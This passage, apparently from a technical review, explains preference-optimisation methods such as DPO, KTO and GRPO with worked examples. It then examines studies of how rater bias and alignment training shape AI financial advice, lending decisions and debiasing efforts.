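Chasing the score alone would cause problems. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that a reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it was trained on, so a language model that moves too far away can earn high scores for bad answers. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, and subtract a penalty for departing from it. Let p(y) be the probability that the model in training gives answer y, and q(y) the probability that the reference model does. For each prompt, training maximises:

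average of r(y) − β × average of log(p(y) / q(y))

Both averages are over the answers the model in training would give. The second average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as their behaviour becomes more different. If the reference model gives answers a and b half the time each, and the model in training gives a 90% of the time and b 10%, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.5), or about 0.37. The number β (beta) sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

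*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that, without the penalty, the best strategy is to always give the top-scoring answer. An answer that 51% of raters preferred would then completely displace one that 49% preferred.

### Deriving the DPO loss

RLHF requires a separate reward model and a steady supply of newly written answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective using only the language model, the reference model and the original pairs. Rafailov and colleagues derived it in these steps:

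1. Because r(y) equals β log exp(r(y) / β), the score and the penalty fit inside one logarithm. The objective becomes −β × average of log[p(y) / (q(y) exp(r(y) / β))].

2. Add up q(y) exp(r(y) / β) over every possible answer and call the total Z. Dividing by Z gives a set of probabilities that add up to 1: p\*(y) = q(y) exp(r(y) / β) / Z.

3. Substituting p\* turns the objective into β log Z − β × average of log(p(y) / p\*(y)). Training cannot change Z. The remaining average is the KL divergence between p and p\*, which is never negative and is zero only when they are identical. The best possible model is therefore p\*.

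4. Taking the logarithm of the formula for p\* and rearranging it gives the score: r(y) = β log(p\*(y) / q(y)) + β log Z.

5. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two scores. Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels: r(a) − r(b) = β log(p\*(a) / q(a)) − β log(p\*(b) / q(b)).

6. Putting this difference into the reward-model loss, with the model in training in place of p\*, gives the DPO loss:

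DPO loss = −log σ(β [log(p(a) / q(a)) − log(p(b) / q(b))])

Step 5 makes the method practical. Nobody can calculate Z, because it is a sum over every answer the model could write, but the probabilities of two particular answers are easy to calculate.

In tests on Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as judge, summaries from a model trained with DPO beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a standard RLHF algorithm. The models tested had at most 6 billion parameters. The two methods can also give different results in practice, because RLHF uses answers the model generates during training, while DPO normally uses a fixed set.

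### One pair, worked through

Training starts with the model identical to the reference model. Both log ratios are zero, so the implied probability that a rater prefers a is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693.

Suppose that after some training, log(p(a) / q(a)) is +2 and log(p(b) / q(b)) is −1. The model is now 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to recommend paying off the card in those exact words, and 0.37 times as likely to give the share fund answer. With β at 0.1:

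- The scaled margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3.
- The implied preference probability is σ(0.3), or about 0.574.
- The loss is −log 0.574, or about 0.554.

The next adjustment is proportional to 1 minus the implied probability, a value that has fallen from 0.5 at the start to 0.426. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore have little further effect, and pairs that it ranks wrongly have the most. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

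Only the gap between the log ratios affects the loss. Ratios of −1 and −4 would also give 0.554, even though the model had become less likely to give either answer. A falling loss therefore does not guarantee that the model gives the preferred answer more often.

If β were 0.5, the same log ratios would give a margin of 1.5, a probability of 0.818 and a loss of 0.201. The model would behave the same, but the same movement would count as a much stronger preference in the loss. To match a 73% preference for a, the log ratios have to differ by 10 when β is 0.1, but only by 2 when β is 0.5. A higher β therefore keeps the trained model closer to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising.

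### Single labels and groups of answers

Pairs can be expensive to collect. A bank with a chat assistant is more likely to have thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of single answers. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed Kahneman-Tversky optimisation for this kind of data. If s is the log ratio log(p(y) / q(y)) for one answer, the loss in its default form is:

- 1 − σ(β(s − z)) for an answer labelled good
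- 1 − σ(β(z − s)) for an answer labelled bad

Here z is an estimate of the model's overall KL divergence from the reference model. With β at 0.1 and z at 1, a good answer with a log ratio of +2 has a loss of 0.475, and a bad one with a log ratio of −1 has a loss of 0.450. Both losses started at 0.5. Because z is subtracted, moving indiscriminately away from the reference model does not lower the loss, since z would rise too.

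The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge gains and losses against a reference point and usually feel losses more strongly. Their theory describes how the rater values an answer, but it does not by itself make the model's financial advice more cautious.

Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO matched or beat DPO in models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. They recommend KTO when each response is rated on its own or when raters contradict one another, and expect DPO to do better on clean, consistent pairs. KTO learns little from examples that are very hard to fit. This helps when the label is a mistake, but it could also cause the model to miss rare, legitimate preferences.

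*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each question, 64 in the original experiments, and a reward model scores them. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers that scored above average more likely and those below average less likely, with a KL penalty as before.

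If four answers score 1, 1, 3 and 3, the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the adjusted scores are −1, −1, +1 and +1. Scores of 5.0, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.1 give the same adjusted scores. A slight preference in the reward model, perhaps for a more formal tone, can therefore have a large effect when the answers would otherwise score about the same.

GRPO can use scores from sources other than raters. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how the developers of DeepSeek-R1 first scored answers with rules that checked correctness, and later added a preference-based reward model. A lender could in principle score decisions by whether borrowers repaid, although it would have no repayment records for the applicants it refused.

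### What the objective rewards

DPO trains a model to favour the answers that labellers preferred. Each term in its loss compares two answers to the same prompt, so the loss never directly compares the answers that two different applicants receive.

Suppose raters see two versions of a loan application that differ only in the applicant's name. They choose "approve" over "deny" 55% of the time for one name and 45% for the other. The average loss is lowest, at 0.688, when the model's implied preferences match those figures. A model that treated the names alike would have a loss of at least 0.693, so training would push it towards unequal treatment.

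The effect on decisions can be much larger than the difference between the raters' choices. By the formula in step 2, the trained model's odds of approval are the reference model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds to the power 1/β. If the reference model approves both versions half the time, complete training leads to these approval rates:

| β | Name that 55% of raters approve | Name that 45% of raters approve |
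|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 12% |

At the common setting of 0.1, a 10-point gap between the raters' choices becomes a 76-point gap between the model's decisions. Real training may stop well short of a gap that large, but it moves in the same direction.

Raising β limits the amplification but preserves more of the reference model's bias. Suppose the reference model denies an application 99% of the time and 60% of raters would approve it. Even with β at 0.1, the fully trained model approves it only 37% of the time. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that DPO can favour the minority's choice in this way, and *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) traces the same problem in RLHF to the reference model.

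The objective does not measure repayment either. A rater who reads an application does not know whether the applicant would repay, so the label records a guess. Similarly, a rater who prefers advice to pay off a credit card does not know whether the borrower is about to lose a job and will need the cash. If raters like confident predictions about share prices, training will produce more of them, whether or not they come true. Expert raters can supply better labels, but accuracy and suitability improve only as far as the raters recognise and reward them.

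### How bias in the labels reaches the model

Choi and colleagues name three ways preference data can become skewed: developers survey an unrepresentative set of people, some groups contribute far more ratings than others, and raters bring their own prejudices. The usual reward-model loss does not counteract any of these, so the researchers added a fairness term.

A reward model can respond to demographic groups even when the labels used to train it do not mention them. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, trained reward models on answers from a Reddit legal advice forum, using upvotes as preferences. They then put different statements in front of the same answer. A reward model based on Llama 2 7B favoured the version beginning "I am a woman" over the one beginning "I am a man" in about 90% of comparisons, and "I am black" over "I am white"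 in about 79%.

These statements could also override quality. When Kumar and colleagues added "I am a woman" only to the answer that Reddit users had ranked lower, the reward model's agreement with the users fell by 18 percentage points. All seven model designs they tested were sensitive to such statements, which they take as evidence that the bias came from the preference data, though similar pretraining text could also explain some of it. The reward model scored answers with almost any personal statement higher than answers with none, so some of the effect may come from opening with a personal statement, whatever its content. The statements were also in the answer, whereas an applicant's details would be in the prompt, so the size of the effect on applicants is unknown.

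The choice of raters affects the model even when nobody is prejudiced. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender. Raters disagreed on 85% of the answers, and men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did. The researchers then used DPO to train separate models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. The models differed by 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points on measures of toxicity and emotional awareness, depending on whether the ratings came from women or men, liberals or conservatives, or white or Black raters.

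Those differences were modest, and people within each group often disagreed too. Training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority rating. Ali and colleagues did not test financial answers, but customers may well disagree as much about what makes good financial advice.

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that treating all raters as if they shared one set of preferences skews a model towards the majority. Suppose 80% of raters are under 50, and 70% of them prefer an answer that recommends shares. Among the older raters, 70% prefer one that recommends a savings account. Overall, 62% of raters choose shares. With β at 0.1 and a reference model equally likely to give either answer, a fully trained model recommends shares 99% of the time, even to older customers, whose age group mostly preferred the savings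 account. Collecting more ratings in the same proportions would not help.

Preferences for style enter in the same way, because a label covers the whole answer and doesn't show which part the rater preferred. If raters usually choose longer answers about credit cards, the model may learn to write at length whether or not the extra sentences help. Replacing human raters with a language model does not solve this. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 preferred longer, more repetitive summaries than people did unless it was prompted to consider conciseness. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) add in *FairJudge* that the order of the answers, their formatting and which model wrote them can also sway such judges.

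Raters' preferences about style can also become a demographic bias. Kumar and colleagues cite Mire and others, who found that reward models penalise African American Language, a dialect many Black Americans speak. A rater may mark down informal grammar only out of concern for professionalism, but the reward model can learn to give lower scores to the way some customers write.

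## How preference training changes financial advice

Developers use preference training mainly to make a model helpful, honest and harmless, usually without investment advice in mind. It could still change that advice, for example by making the model less likely to recommend shares. This would protect clients who cannot afford a loss, but others would miss out on returns.

### Ethical training and appetite for risk

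Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied this effect in *AI as Decision-Maker*, first posted in 2024 and last revised in December 2025. They gave 50 models five tasks that measure willingness to take risks, and repeated each task 100 times. In one task, a model has $10 and can bet any part of it, with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake. Each dollar staked gains 15.5 cents on average (0.33 × $2.50 − 0.67 × $1), so an investor indifferent to risk would stake all $10. In a more realistic task, the model chooses how much to put in a share index fund, which returns an average of 9.08% a year, rather than Treasury bonds, which return an average of 4.25%. It answers with a score from 0 (nothing in the fund) to 10 (everything).

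Average scores on the realistic task ranged from 1.9 to 9.0. Models placed higher in a commercial safety ranking tended to be more cautious, but safety rank explained only about 8% of the variation in how the models ranked on this task.

To test for a causal effect, the researchers trained five of the models further on 178 questions and answers about harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty. In one example, a user asks how to make a bomb and the model declines. The effects were largest in Mistral 7B, which gave the approved answer only about half the time before training. The researchers trained one version of Mistral 7B on each value and another on all three.

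| Version of Mistral 7B | Stake in the gamble (of $10) | Stake when told to be risk-loving | Index fund score (of 10) | Score when told to be risk-loving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.65 | 8.76 | 5.84 | 7.23 |
| Harmlessness | 3.62 | 9.00 | 5.40 | 7.12 |
| Helpfulness | 4.71 | 8.62 | 6.92 | 8.70 |
| Honesty | 3.77 | 4.01 | 6.26 | 7.30 |
| All three | 1.05 | 0.00 | 3.49 | 3.92 |

With $100 to stake, the original model put $58.75 into the gamble and the version trained on all three values put in nothing. In the realistic task, a drop from 5.84 to 3.49 is like cutting the allocation to shares from 58% to 35%. At the returns stated in the prompt, that lowers the expected annual gain from about 7.1% to 5.9%.

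Ouyang and colleagues conclude that alignment creates a caution that prompts cannot easily override. This is true of the version trained on all three values, but the harmlessness and helpfulness versions took about as much risk as the original, or more, when told to take risks. The fully trained version seems to have stopped responding to instructions about risk in either direction. Its index fund score was 3.61 when it was told to be risk-averse and 3.92 when it was told to be risk-loving.

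### Did the training cause the change?

Comparing a model with its own earlier version rules out differences in size, design and pretraining as explanations. The extra training therefore almost certainly changed Mistral's answers, but it is less clear that the ethical content was responsible. The researchers report no control model trained on a similar number of neutral questions, such as cooking questions, and training on such a small set can disturb a model in unrelated ways. The fully trained Mistral shows signs of this, as its accuracy fell from 70% to 17% on questions about sentiment and from 33% to 10% on riddles.

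The direction of the change also depended on the task. All the trained versions bet less in the gamble, but the helpfulness and honesty versions put more into the index fund than the original did. Ethical training therefore seems to have done more than make the models cautious, since caution alone should have lowered their index fund investments too.

Across the five models, Ouyang and colleagues estimate that a 10% increase in the ethics score reduces risk appetite by 2% to 8%. Five models are few for such an estimate, and one of them, GPT-4o, hardly changed on either measure. Before any extra training, GPT-4o already gave the approved answer to 98% of the harmlessness questions, yet its index fund score was 6.71, higher than the original Mistral's, so a model can evidently score well on harmlessness and still be fairly willing to buy shares.

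The researchers used supervised fine-tuning, the same kind of training as instruction tuning, rather than preference optimisation. A direct test would measure the same model before and after preference optimisation, alongside a control trained on neutral pairs.

The researchers also had each version of Mistral read transcripts of earnings calls from large US companies and predict whether the company would increase its capital spending. A prediction of a substantial increase scored 1 and a substantial decrease scored −1. The average score fell from 0.124 for the original to 0.001 for the version trained on all three values. The researchers interpret this drop as excessive caution that could lead to underinvestment. But "no change" and "no information is provided" both scored 0, so the model may instead have stopped finding relevant information. The versions trained on one value made lower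 forecasts than the original, but ones more closely related to what companies later spent.

### Training a model to match the client's attitude to risk

A developer could train a model to adjust its caution to each client, rather than make every answer more or less cautious. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) tried this with DPO in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*. They had a large model invent 400 personas, half of them women, with ages, jobs, hobbies and political views. They gave these personas to two small models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

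When asked what type of investor each person was, Llama called 94.5% of the women and 24.5% of the men risk-averse. For OLMo, the figures were 90% and 16%. In a second test, the models played each person and divided $10 between an S&P 500 fund and Treasury notes. Llama put an average of $5.11 into the fund when playing women and $6.33 when playing men. It also put less into the fund when playing people in their fifties ($4.31) than people in their twenties ($6.51).

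Liu and colleagues consider these results reasonable because earlier research found that women and older people are more cautious on average. But an average difference does not justify putting nearly all women in one category. The large model also gave the invented men and women different jobs and hobbies, which may explain some of the gap.

The third test used gambles, such as a 30% chance of $200 and a 70% chance of $100, worth $130 on average. The model compared each gamble with a list of certain amounts. If it would accept $126 for certain but not $112, it valued the gamble at less than $130, a sign of risk aversion. The researchers used these answers to estimate how strongly each persona felt about gains and losses:

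value of gaining x dollars = x^α

value of losing x dollars = −λx^β

A larger α means more appetite for risk when pursuing gains, and a larger λ means losses weigh more heavily. These estimates hardly differed between men and women or between age groups, so the models' assumptions about people did not carry over to the harder task. Llama's λ was about 0.5 for both men and women, whereas the usual human aversion to losses would require a λ above 1 if α and β were equal.

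For the DPO training, Liu and colleagues labelled each persona with its classification from the first test. The preferred answer was a statement that fitted the label, such as "It feels thrilling to place risky bets or gambles" for someone labelled risk-seeking. The rejected answer came from a different category. They then tested the models on new personas whose descriptions made their attitudes to gains and losses clear.

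After training, Llama's λ moved in the intended direction, rising from 0.32 to 0.55 for people described as cautious about both gains and losses and falling from 0.42 to 0.16 for people described as bold about both. Scores on the MMLU knowledge test did not change. However, α changed by at most 0.01, and Llama was still a poor stand-in for a cautious investor. By its estimated values, losing $100 mattered to such a person only 37% as much as gaining $100, up from 28% before training.

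### Learning from what clients bought

In *Aligning Language Models with Investor and Market Behavior for Financial Recommendations*, Spadea and Seneviratne (2025) used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation to train a recommender called FLARKO on labels from real transactions. They labelled a recommended asset good if the customer bought it within the next 180 days and it made a positive return over the same period, so an asset that rose counted as bad if the customer had not bought it.

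They trained Qwen3 models of several sizes and varied whether the prompt included the customer's past transactions, market prices, both or neither. The table gives the best result on each measure and one result from the largest model. The figures show how often a model's top three suggestions included an asset that the customer later bought, one that made money, or one that met both conditions.

| Model and data in the prompt | Bought | Made money | Both |
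|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, market prices | 53% | 52% | 34% |
| 1.7 billion, neither | 50% | 62% | 37% |
| 4 billion, both | 27% | 64% | 16% |
| 8 billion, past transactions | 45% | 58% | 36% |

The most profitable version of FLARKO was much worse at predicting what customers would buy. Six of the nine simpler recommenders beat FLARKO on profitability, but all nine were worse at finding profitable assets that customers would buy. Spadea and Seneviratne argue that giving up some profit is justified because customers ignore advice that does not suit them.

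A label that rewards recommending funds that match a customer's purchases and rise in value doesn't measure whether those funds suit the customer. If someone habitually buys funds with high fees, the label rewards recommending more of them as long as they rise. It also doesn't account for how much risk the customer took to earn the return.

The model with the best combined score had no information about the customer, so it cannot have tailored its suggestions. It may have learned which assets were popular and rising. The reported margins of error imply only about 78 test cases for that result. Spadea and Seneviratne also give no scores for the same models without preference optimisation, so it is unknown how much the training contributed.

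### What clients like and what serves them

Past purchases are an imperfect guide to a client's interests because people sometimes act against their own goals. In *Conv-FinRe*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) had ten people choose among ten stocks in a simulated market. From each person's choices, they estimated how much that person disliked volatility and large falls, and ranked the stocks accordingly. Models whose rankings were close to this one often failed to predict what the person chose. The ranking used only seven days of price history, so it is a weak guide to long-term interests, but the result shows that imitating clients and serving their preferences can be different goals.

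Clients' opinions of an adviser can be misleading too. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, compared two advisers built on Llama 3.1 8B. They prompted one to be extroverted, agreeable and open, and the other to be conscientious and reserved. Each of 31 participants tried both, playing an investor with set goals, such as steady income from established companies. Each adviser interviewed the participant about those goals, then discussed four stocks. The participant ranked the stocks, and the researchers compared the ranking with an expert's.

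The researchers measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. With four stocks, swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking lowers it to 0.8. Participants averaged 0.12 with the extroverted adviser and 0.26 with the conscientious one. Yet they said they were more willing to use the extroverted adviser (5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.89), and the difference was statistically significant.

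The paper's abstract also reports greater satisfaction with the extroverted adviser, but that difference (5.58 versus 5.27) could easily be chance. Participants reported significantly more emotional trust in the extroverted adviser only when both advisers had understood most of their goals. Takayanagi and colleagues do not report a significance test for the difference in decision quality between the two advisers. The safest conclusion is that participants preferred an adviser that helped them no more than the other, and possibly less.

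A companion study of 29 people gives clearer evidence that clients struggle to judge advice. It compared an adviser that knew the client's goals with one that did not. Agreement with the expert was 0.48 when the adviser understood most of the goals and −0.23 when it did not, so a misinformed adviser led people towards unsuitable stocks. Yet participants rated the two advisers similarly for trust and usefulness.

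The researchers set the advisers' personalities through prompts, so the experiment did not test training. But if a developer used ratings like these as preference labels, training would reward the extroverted adviser's manner. In *High-Stakes Personalization*, Sawant (2026) argues that optimising for approval is the wrong objective when satisfaction and quality move in opposite directions. Sawant draws on experience building InvestMate, a portfolio assistant that records why investors bought something and warns them when they act against their own reasons. It grades past investments on the quality of the reasoning, so a sound decision that lost money can score higher than a lucky impulse.

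Grading the reasoning avoids rewarding luck, and expert raters could apply the same standard when labelling answers for training. Expert labelling would cost more than collecting clicks from clients, and Sawant has not tested whether this approach produces better advice.

### Willingness and capacity to take risks

Advice can also match what a client says and still be unsuitable. Suitability rules require an adviser to consider both a client's willingness to take risks and their capacity to bear losses. A client may describe themselves as an aggressive investor but have little saved, two children and a house deposit to pay in three years.

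Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, tested whether models consider both. They invented 1,000 clients, varying details such as age, income, savings, debt, dependants and stated risk tolerance almost independently of one another. GPT-4o and three GPT-5.4 models built a portfolio for each client from 20 products. The researchers then fitted simpler statistical models to predict the portfolios and measured how much each detail contributed to the predictions.

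Stated risk tolerance accounted for most of the predictive weight in the decision about shares: 88% for GPT-4o, 69% for GPT-5.4 Nano, 55% for GPT-5.4 and 54% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Ross and Lo call this heuristic collapse, meaning that a decision that should depend on many facts is reduced to a rule of thumb. An individual portfolio can look sensible, so the problem is visible only when many clients' portfolios are compared.

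Capacity mattered in some decisions. For GPT-5.4, the client's liquid assets had the most influence on how much to keep in cash, though they carried only 30% of the weight. Requiring the models to search the web before answering lowered the weight on risk tolerance in GPT-4o's share decisions to 81%, but raised it to 63% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

A model should not recommend nearly the same amount of shares to two self-described aggressive investors when only one can afford a crash. Giving risk tolerance a large weight is not wrong in itself, and nobody knows the correct weight. Ross and Lo did not examine how preference training affects this behaviour, so their results are not evidence that it is the cause. The models could have learned the behaviour from investment writing that sorts people into conservative and aggressive types.

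### Could more caution affect some groups more than others?

As the evidence on financial advice showed, several models recommend slightly fewer shares to women than to men. Liu and colleagues also found that two small models assumed nearly all women were risk-averse. None of the training studies described here measured whether training widened or narrowed the gap between groups, so the possible effects below are conjecture.

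Preference training could cost one group more than another even if it shifts the advice to both by the same amount. Suppose training lowers the recommended share of savings in equities from 60% to 40% for men and from 55% to 35% for women. The gap stays at 5 points, but the extra return from holding equities falls by 33% for men and 36% for women. Within each group, the change would most hurt people with decades to invest and enough savings to survive a crash, while helping people who could not afford a loss.

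Training could also make advice more cautious for one group than another. Liu and colleagues, for example, used the model's own classifications of people to determine which statements it learned to prefer for each person. The model classified over 90% of women as risk-averse, so the training mostly rewarded cautious statements for women. The researchers did not report results by gender after training, so their results don't show whether this changed the advice women would get.

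A model that relies on stated risk tolerance could produce a gender gap without reacting to gender. If women described themselves as more cautious than men with the same finances, the model would recommend fewer shares to them. That would respect a considered preference, but it could also penalise someone for modesty or unfamiliarity with investing. Some indirect evidence supports this explanation, since differences in how men and women worded their requests explained more of GPT-5.2's gap than the gender label did. Ross and Lo did not include gender in their client profiles.

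In lending, greater caution would probably affect borderline applicants most. Suppose a model approves applicants whose default risk it estimates at below 10%, and training lowers that limit to 8%. If 5% of applicants in group A and 12% in group B fall between the two limits, approval rates drop by 5 percentage points in A and 12 in B. A matched-application test would not detect the change, because the model would still treat identical applications alike. But Ouyang and colleagues did not test loan decisions, and caution about gambles may not carry over to them.

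Researchers could test for unequal effects by giving a model matched prompts before and after preference training. If the recommended share of equities fell from 60% to 50% for men and from 55% to 40% for women, the gap would have grown from 5 percentage points to 10. Repeating the test on a copy trained on unrelated preferences would show how much of that growth came from further training of any kind.

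## Preference optimisation as a way to reduce bias

Suppose a model approves a loan application with probability 0.9 under name A and 0.8 when the same application is under name B. A developer who wants to close the gap with preference optimisation has to decide which answer is better, but can't tell from the two probabilities alone, because the model could be too harsh on B, too generous to A, or wrong about both. The developer therefore needs a separate target, which could come from a human rater, the model's own answer when the prompt leaves out the name, or the record of whether the borrower repaid.

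### Building pairs for a loan decision

The table shows a training pair for each kind of target. Every prompt includes a name, because the model has to learn how to respond when one is present. The developer makes a copy of each application for each name.

| Source of the target | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human rater | The decision the rater chooses | The other decision |
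| Answer without the name | A decision the model gives when the name is missing | A decision the model gives when the name is present |
| Recorded repayment | "Approve" if the borrower repaid, "deny" if not | The opposite |

Raters who see applicants' names may pass on their own bias. Hiding the names prevents this but does not close the gap in approval rates that the model already has. A fully trained DPO model multiplies its starting odds of approval by a factor that depends on the raters' choices. When the names are hidden, this factor is the same for two applications that differ only in the name. Suppose the starting odds are 9 to 1 (90% approval) for name A and 4 to 1 (80%) for name B. If 60% of raters would approve and β, the setting that keeps the model near its starting point, is 0.5, the factor is (0.6 / 0.4)², or 2.25. Approval rises to 95% for A and 90% for B, so the model still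 denies B about twice as often.

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) argues that standard reward models and GRPO, which scores groups of answers, do not enforce equal treatment. It proposes training objectives that do.

The answer without the name gives the two copies different labels, which can close the gap. Suppose the model approves with probability 0.85 when it sees no name. A pair is informative only when the two decisions differ. For B, the preferred answer is "approve" and the rejected one "deny" in 0.85 × 0.2, or 17%, of pairs, and the reverse holds in 0.15 × 0.8, or 12%. The pairs therefore push B's approval rate up, and the same calculation shows that they push A's down. Complete training would have these results:

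| β | Approval for A | Approval for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 89% |
| 0.1 | 8% | 99% |

At the common setting of 0.1, training creates a very large bias in the opposite direction. In practice, training usually stops well before that point, but a developer would still need to measure the gap during training and stop when it closes.

This target takes little work to produce because the model supplies both answers. However, 0.85 may be wrong, since the model could be assessing the applicant's finances incorrectly or relying on a proxy that remains after the name is removed.

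Repayment is closest to what a lender cares about, but lenders have no repayment records for the people they refused. DPO pairs based on repayment also have the same flaw as pairs based on labels from raters who can't see names, because both copies of an application get the same label. Supervised training, which directly raises the probability of the recorded answer, does not have this flaw. If 85% of similar borrowers repaid, and each appears in the training data under both names, the supervised loss is lowest when the model approves each copy 85% of the time.

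### BiasDPO

Early work relied on human judgement to decide which answers a model should prefer. In *BiasDPO*, Allam (2024) wrote prompts likely to draw out stereotypes about gender, race or religion, each with a biased and an unbiased completion, and used GPT-4 to help extend the set to more than 1,100 examples. One prompt asks the model to choose "he" or "she" for a nurse. The preferred completion says that the answer cannot be determined, and the rejected one chooses "she" because nurses are usually women.

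Allam used the pairs to train Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, and tested it on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. Half of BBQ's questions are ambiguous, meaning the text does not contain the answer and the correct choice is "unknown" or something similar. The other half give enough information to identify the right person. Phi-2's accuracy rose from 50% to 65%.

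The best version used identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' log ratios widens. IPO instead penalises the squared distance between that gap and a fixed target of 1 / (2β), so widening the gap past the target raises the loss.

Allam chose the loss and the value of β using BBQ scores and then reported the same scores, which probably makes the method look better than it is. Allam also describes the trained model as better than the original on every benchmark, but the paper's table shows that the trained model produced slightly more toxic text about race and religion on BOLD, a test of open-ended writing.

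The main limitation for a lender is that the preference pairs only discourage stereotyped statements. A model can avoid all such statements and still approve applicants from one demographic group more often than those from another.

### Debiasing-DPO

Nam and Demszky (2026), in *Mitigating LLM biases toward spurious social contexts using direct preference optimization*, studied teacher evaluation rather than credit. Models rated the teaching in transcripts of school maths lessons, and the researchers compared the ratings with experts' scores. They then added a fact that should not change a transcript's rating, such as the teacher's experience or qualifications. For preference optimisation, they used the answer the model gave without that fact as the target.

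Such facts moved the models' ratings by up to 1.48 points on a seven-point scale, with the largest shift in Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. When the prompt mentioned a rating that the user had already given, the ratings from OpenAI's GPT-5 moved by up to 2.82 points. Instructions did little to reduce these effects. After the researchers told GPT-5 to consider only relevant information, the effect of the teacher's experience on its ratings of classroom management rose from 0.37 to 0.45 points.

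Debiasing-DPO works in four steps:

1. The model reads the transcript alone and writes its reasoning and a score. This becomes the preferred answer.
2. The model does the same with the irrelevant fact added. This becomes the rejected answer.
3. DPO makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with the irrelevant fact in the prompt.
4. Supervised training raises the probability of the expert's score.

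Steps 3 and 4 happen together, because the method minimises a weighted sum of the two losses.

The pairs include reasoning because the irrelevant fact affects the reasoning as well as the final score. When given an unfavourable fact about the teacher, the models dwelt on faults in a lesson they had otherwise described favourably. Including reasoning also makes more pairs useful, since two explanations usually differ even when the scores match.

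Ordinary DPO often removed bias by giving everyone the same score, and the supervised part stops the model from doing this. The table shows the results for ratings of instructional support. "Bias" is the average difference between ratings given with favourable and unfavourable facts about the teacher's experience, and "correlation" measures agreement with the experts' ranking. The ordinary DPO in the table used pairs of scores, one given without the irrelevant fact and one with it.

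| Model | Bias: original | Bias: ordinary DPO | Bias: Debiasing-DPO | Correlation: original | Correlation: ordinary DPO | Correlation: Debiasing-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.19 | −0.08 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.13 | −0.01 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.21 | Same score for all | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.08 | Same score for all | 0.21 |

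Debiasing-DPO cut bias by 84% on average and raised the correlation by 52%. Much of the 52% increase came from Llama 3.1 8B, which started from a correlation of only 0.08. The correlation rose by about 16% on average for the other three models. None of the four ended above 0.23, so they were still poor at judging teaching. Qwen2.5 7B's typical error grew from 1.51 points to 1.80.

Supervised training alone did not remove the bias. It left the bias of three models about the same and raised Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.23 to 1.20. The supervised loss in the paper uses prompts without the irrelevant fact, so it cannot teach the model to disregard that fact. A lender could run into the same problem if it trained a model on repayment records with the names removed, then used it on applications with names.

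*Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that supervised training succeeded where preference learning failed. The task was to describe people in various occupations using at least one assertive trait and one caring trait. The DPO training used 750 pairs, and the paper points out that the DPO loss encourages a relative preference rather than compliance with an explicit rule. A model can learn to prefer the balanced description in a pair to the unbalanced one and still often write neither.

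Nam and Demszky trained models only on statements about teachers' experience, then tested them with other facts about teachers. The effect of qualifications and education shrank in 11 of 12 cases, but results for demographics were less consistent. Before training, all four models rated the same lesson lower when told that the teacher was a white woman than when told it was a Black man. Training nearly eliminated that gap in three models but widened it from 0.11 to 0.24 points in Qwen2.5 7B. Training a lending model to ignore one signal therefore might not stop another from affecting its decisions about applicants.

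It is also unclear which part of the method matters most. The main comparison has no version that combines supervised training with pairs of bare scores, so the benefit of using reasoning is unproven.

### Fairness Aware Reward Optimization

Instead of changing the pairs, Choi and colleagues changed the loss that a reward model learns from. Their method, FARO, trains the reward model to predict raters' preferences while keeping a chosen gap between groups below a limit:

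reward-model loss + λ × (gap between groups − allowed gap)

The multiplier λ controls how strongly training penalises the gap. It rises while the gap is over the limit and falls, to zero if necessary, once the gap is under it, so the developer doesn't need to guess in advance how heavily to weight fairness.

Let p be the probability that the reward model gives to the answer the rater preferred. The method offers three definitions of the gap:

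- **Demographic parity:** the average of p should be equal across groups.
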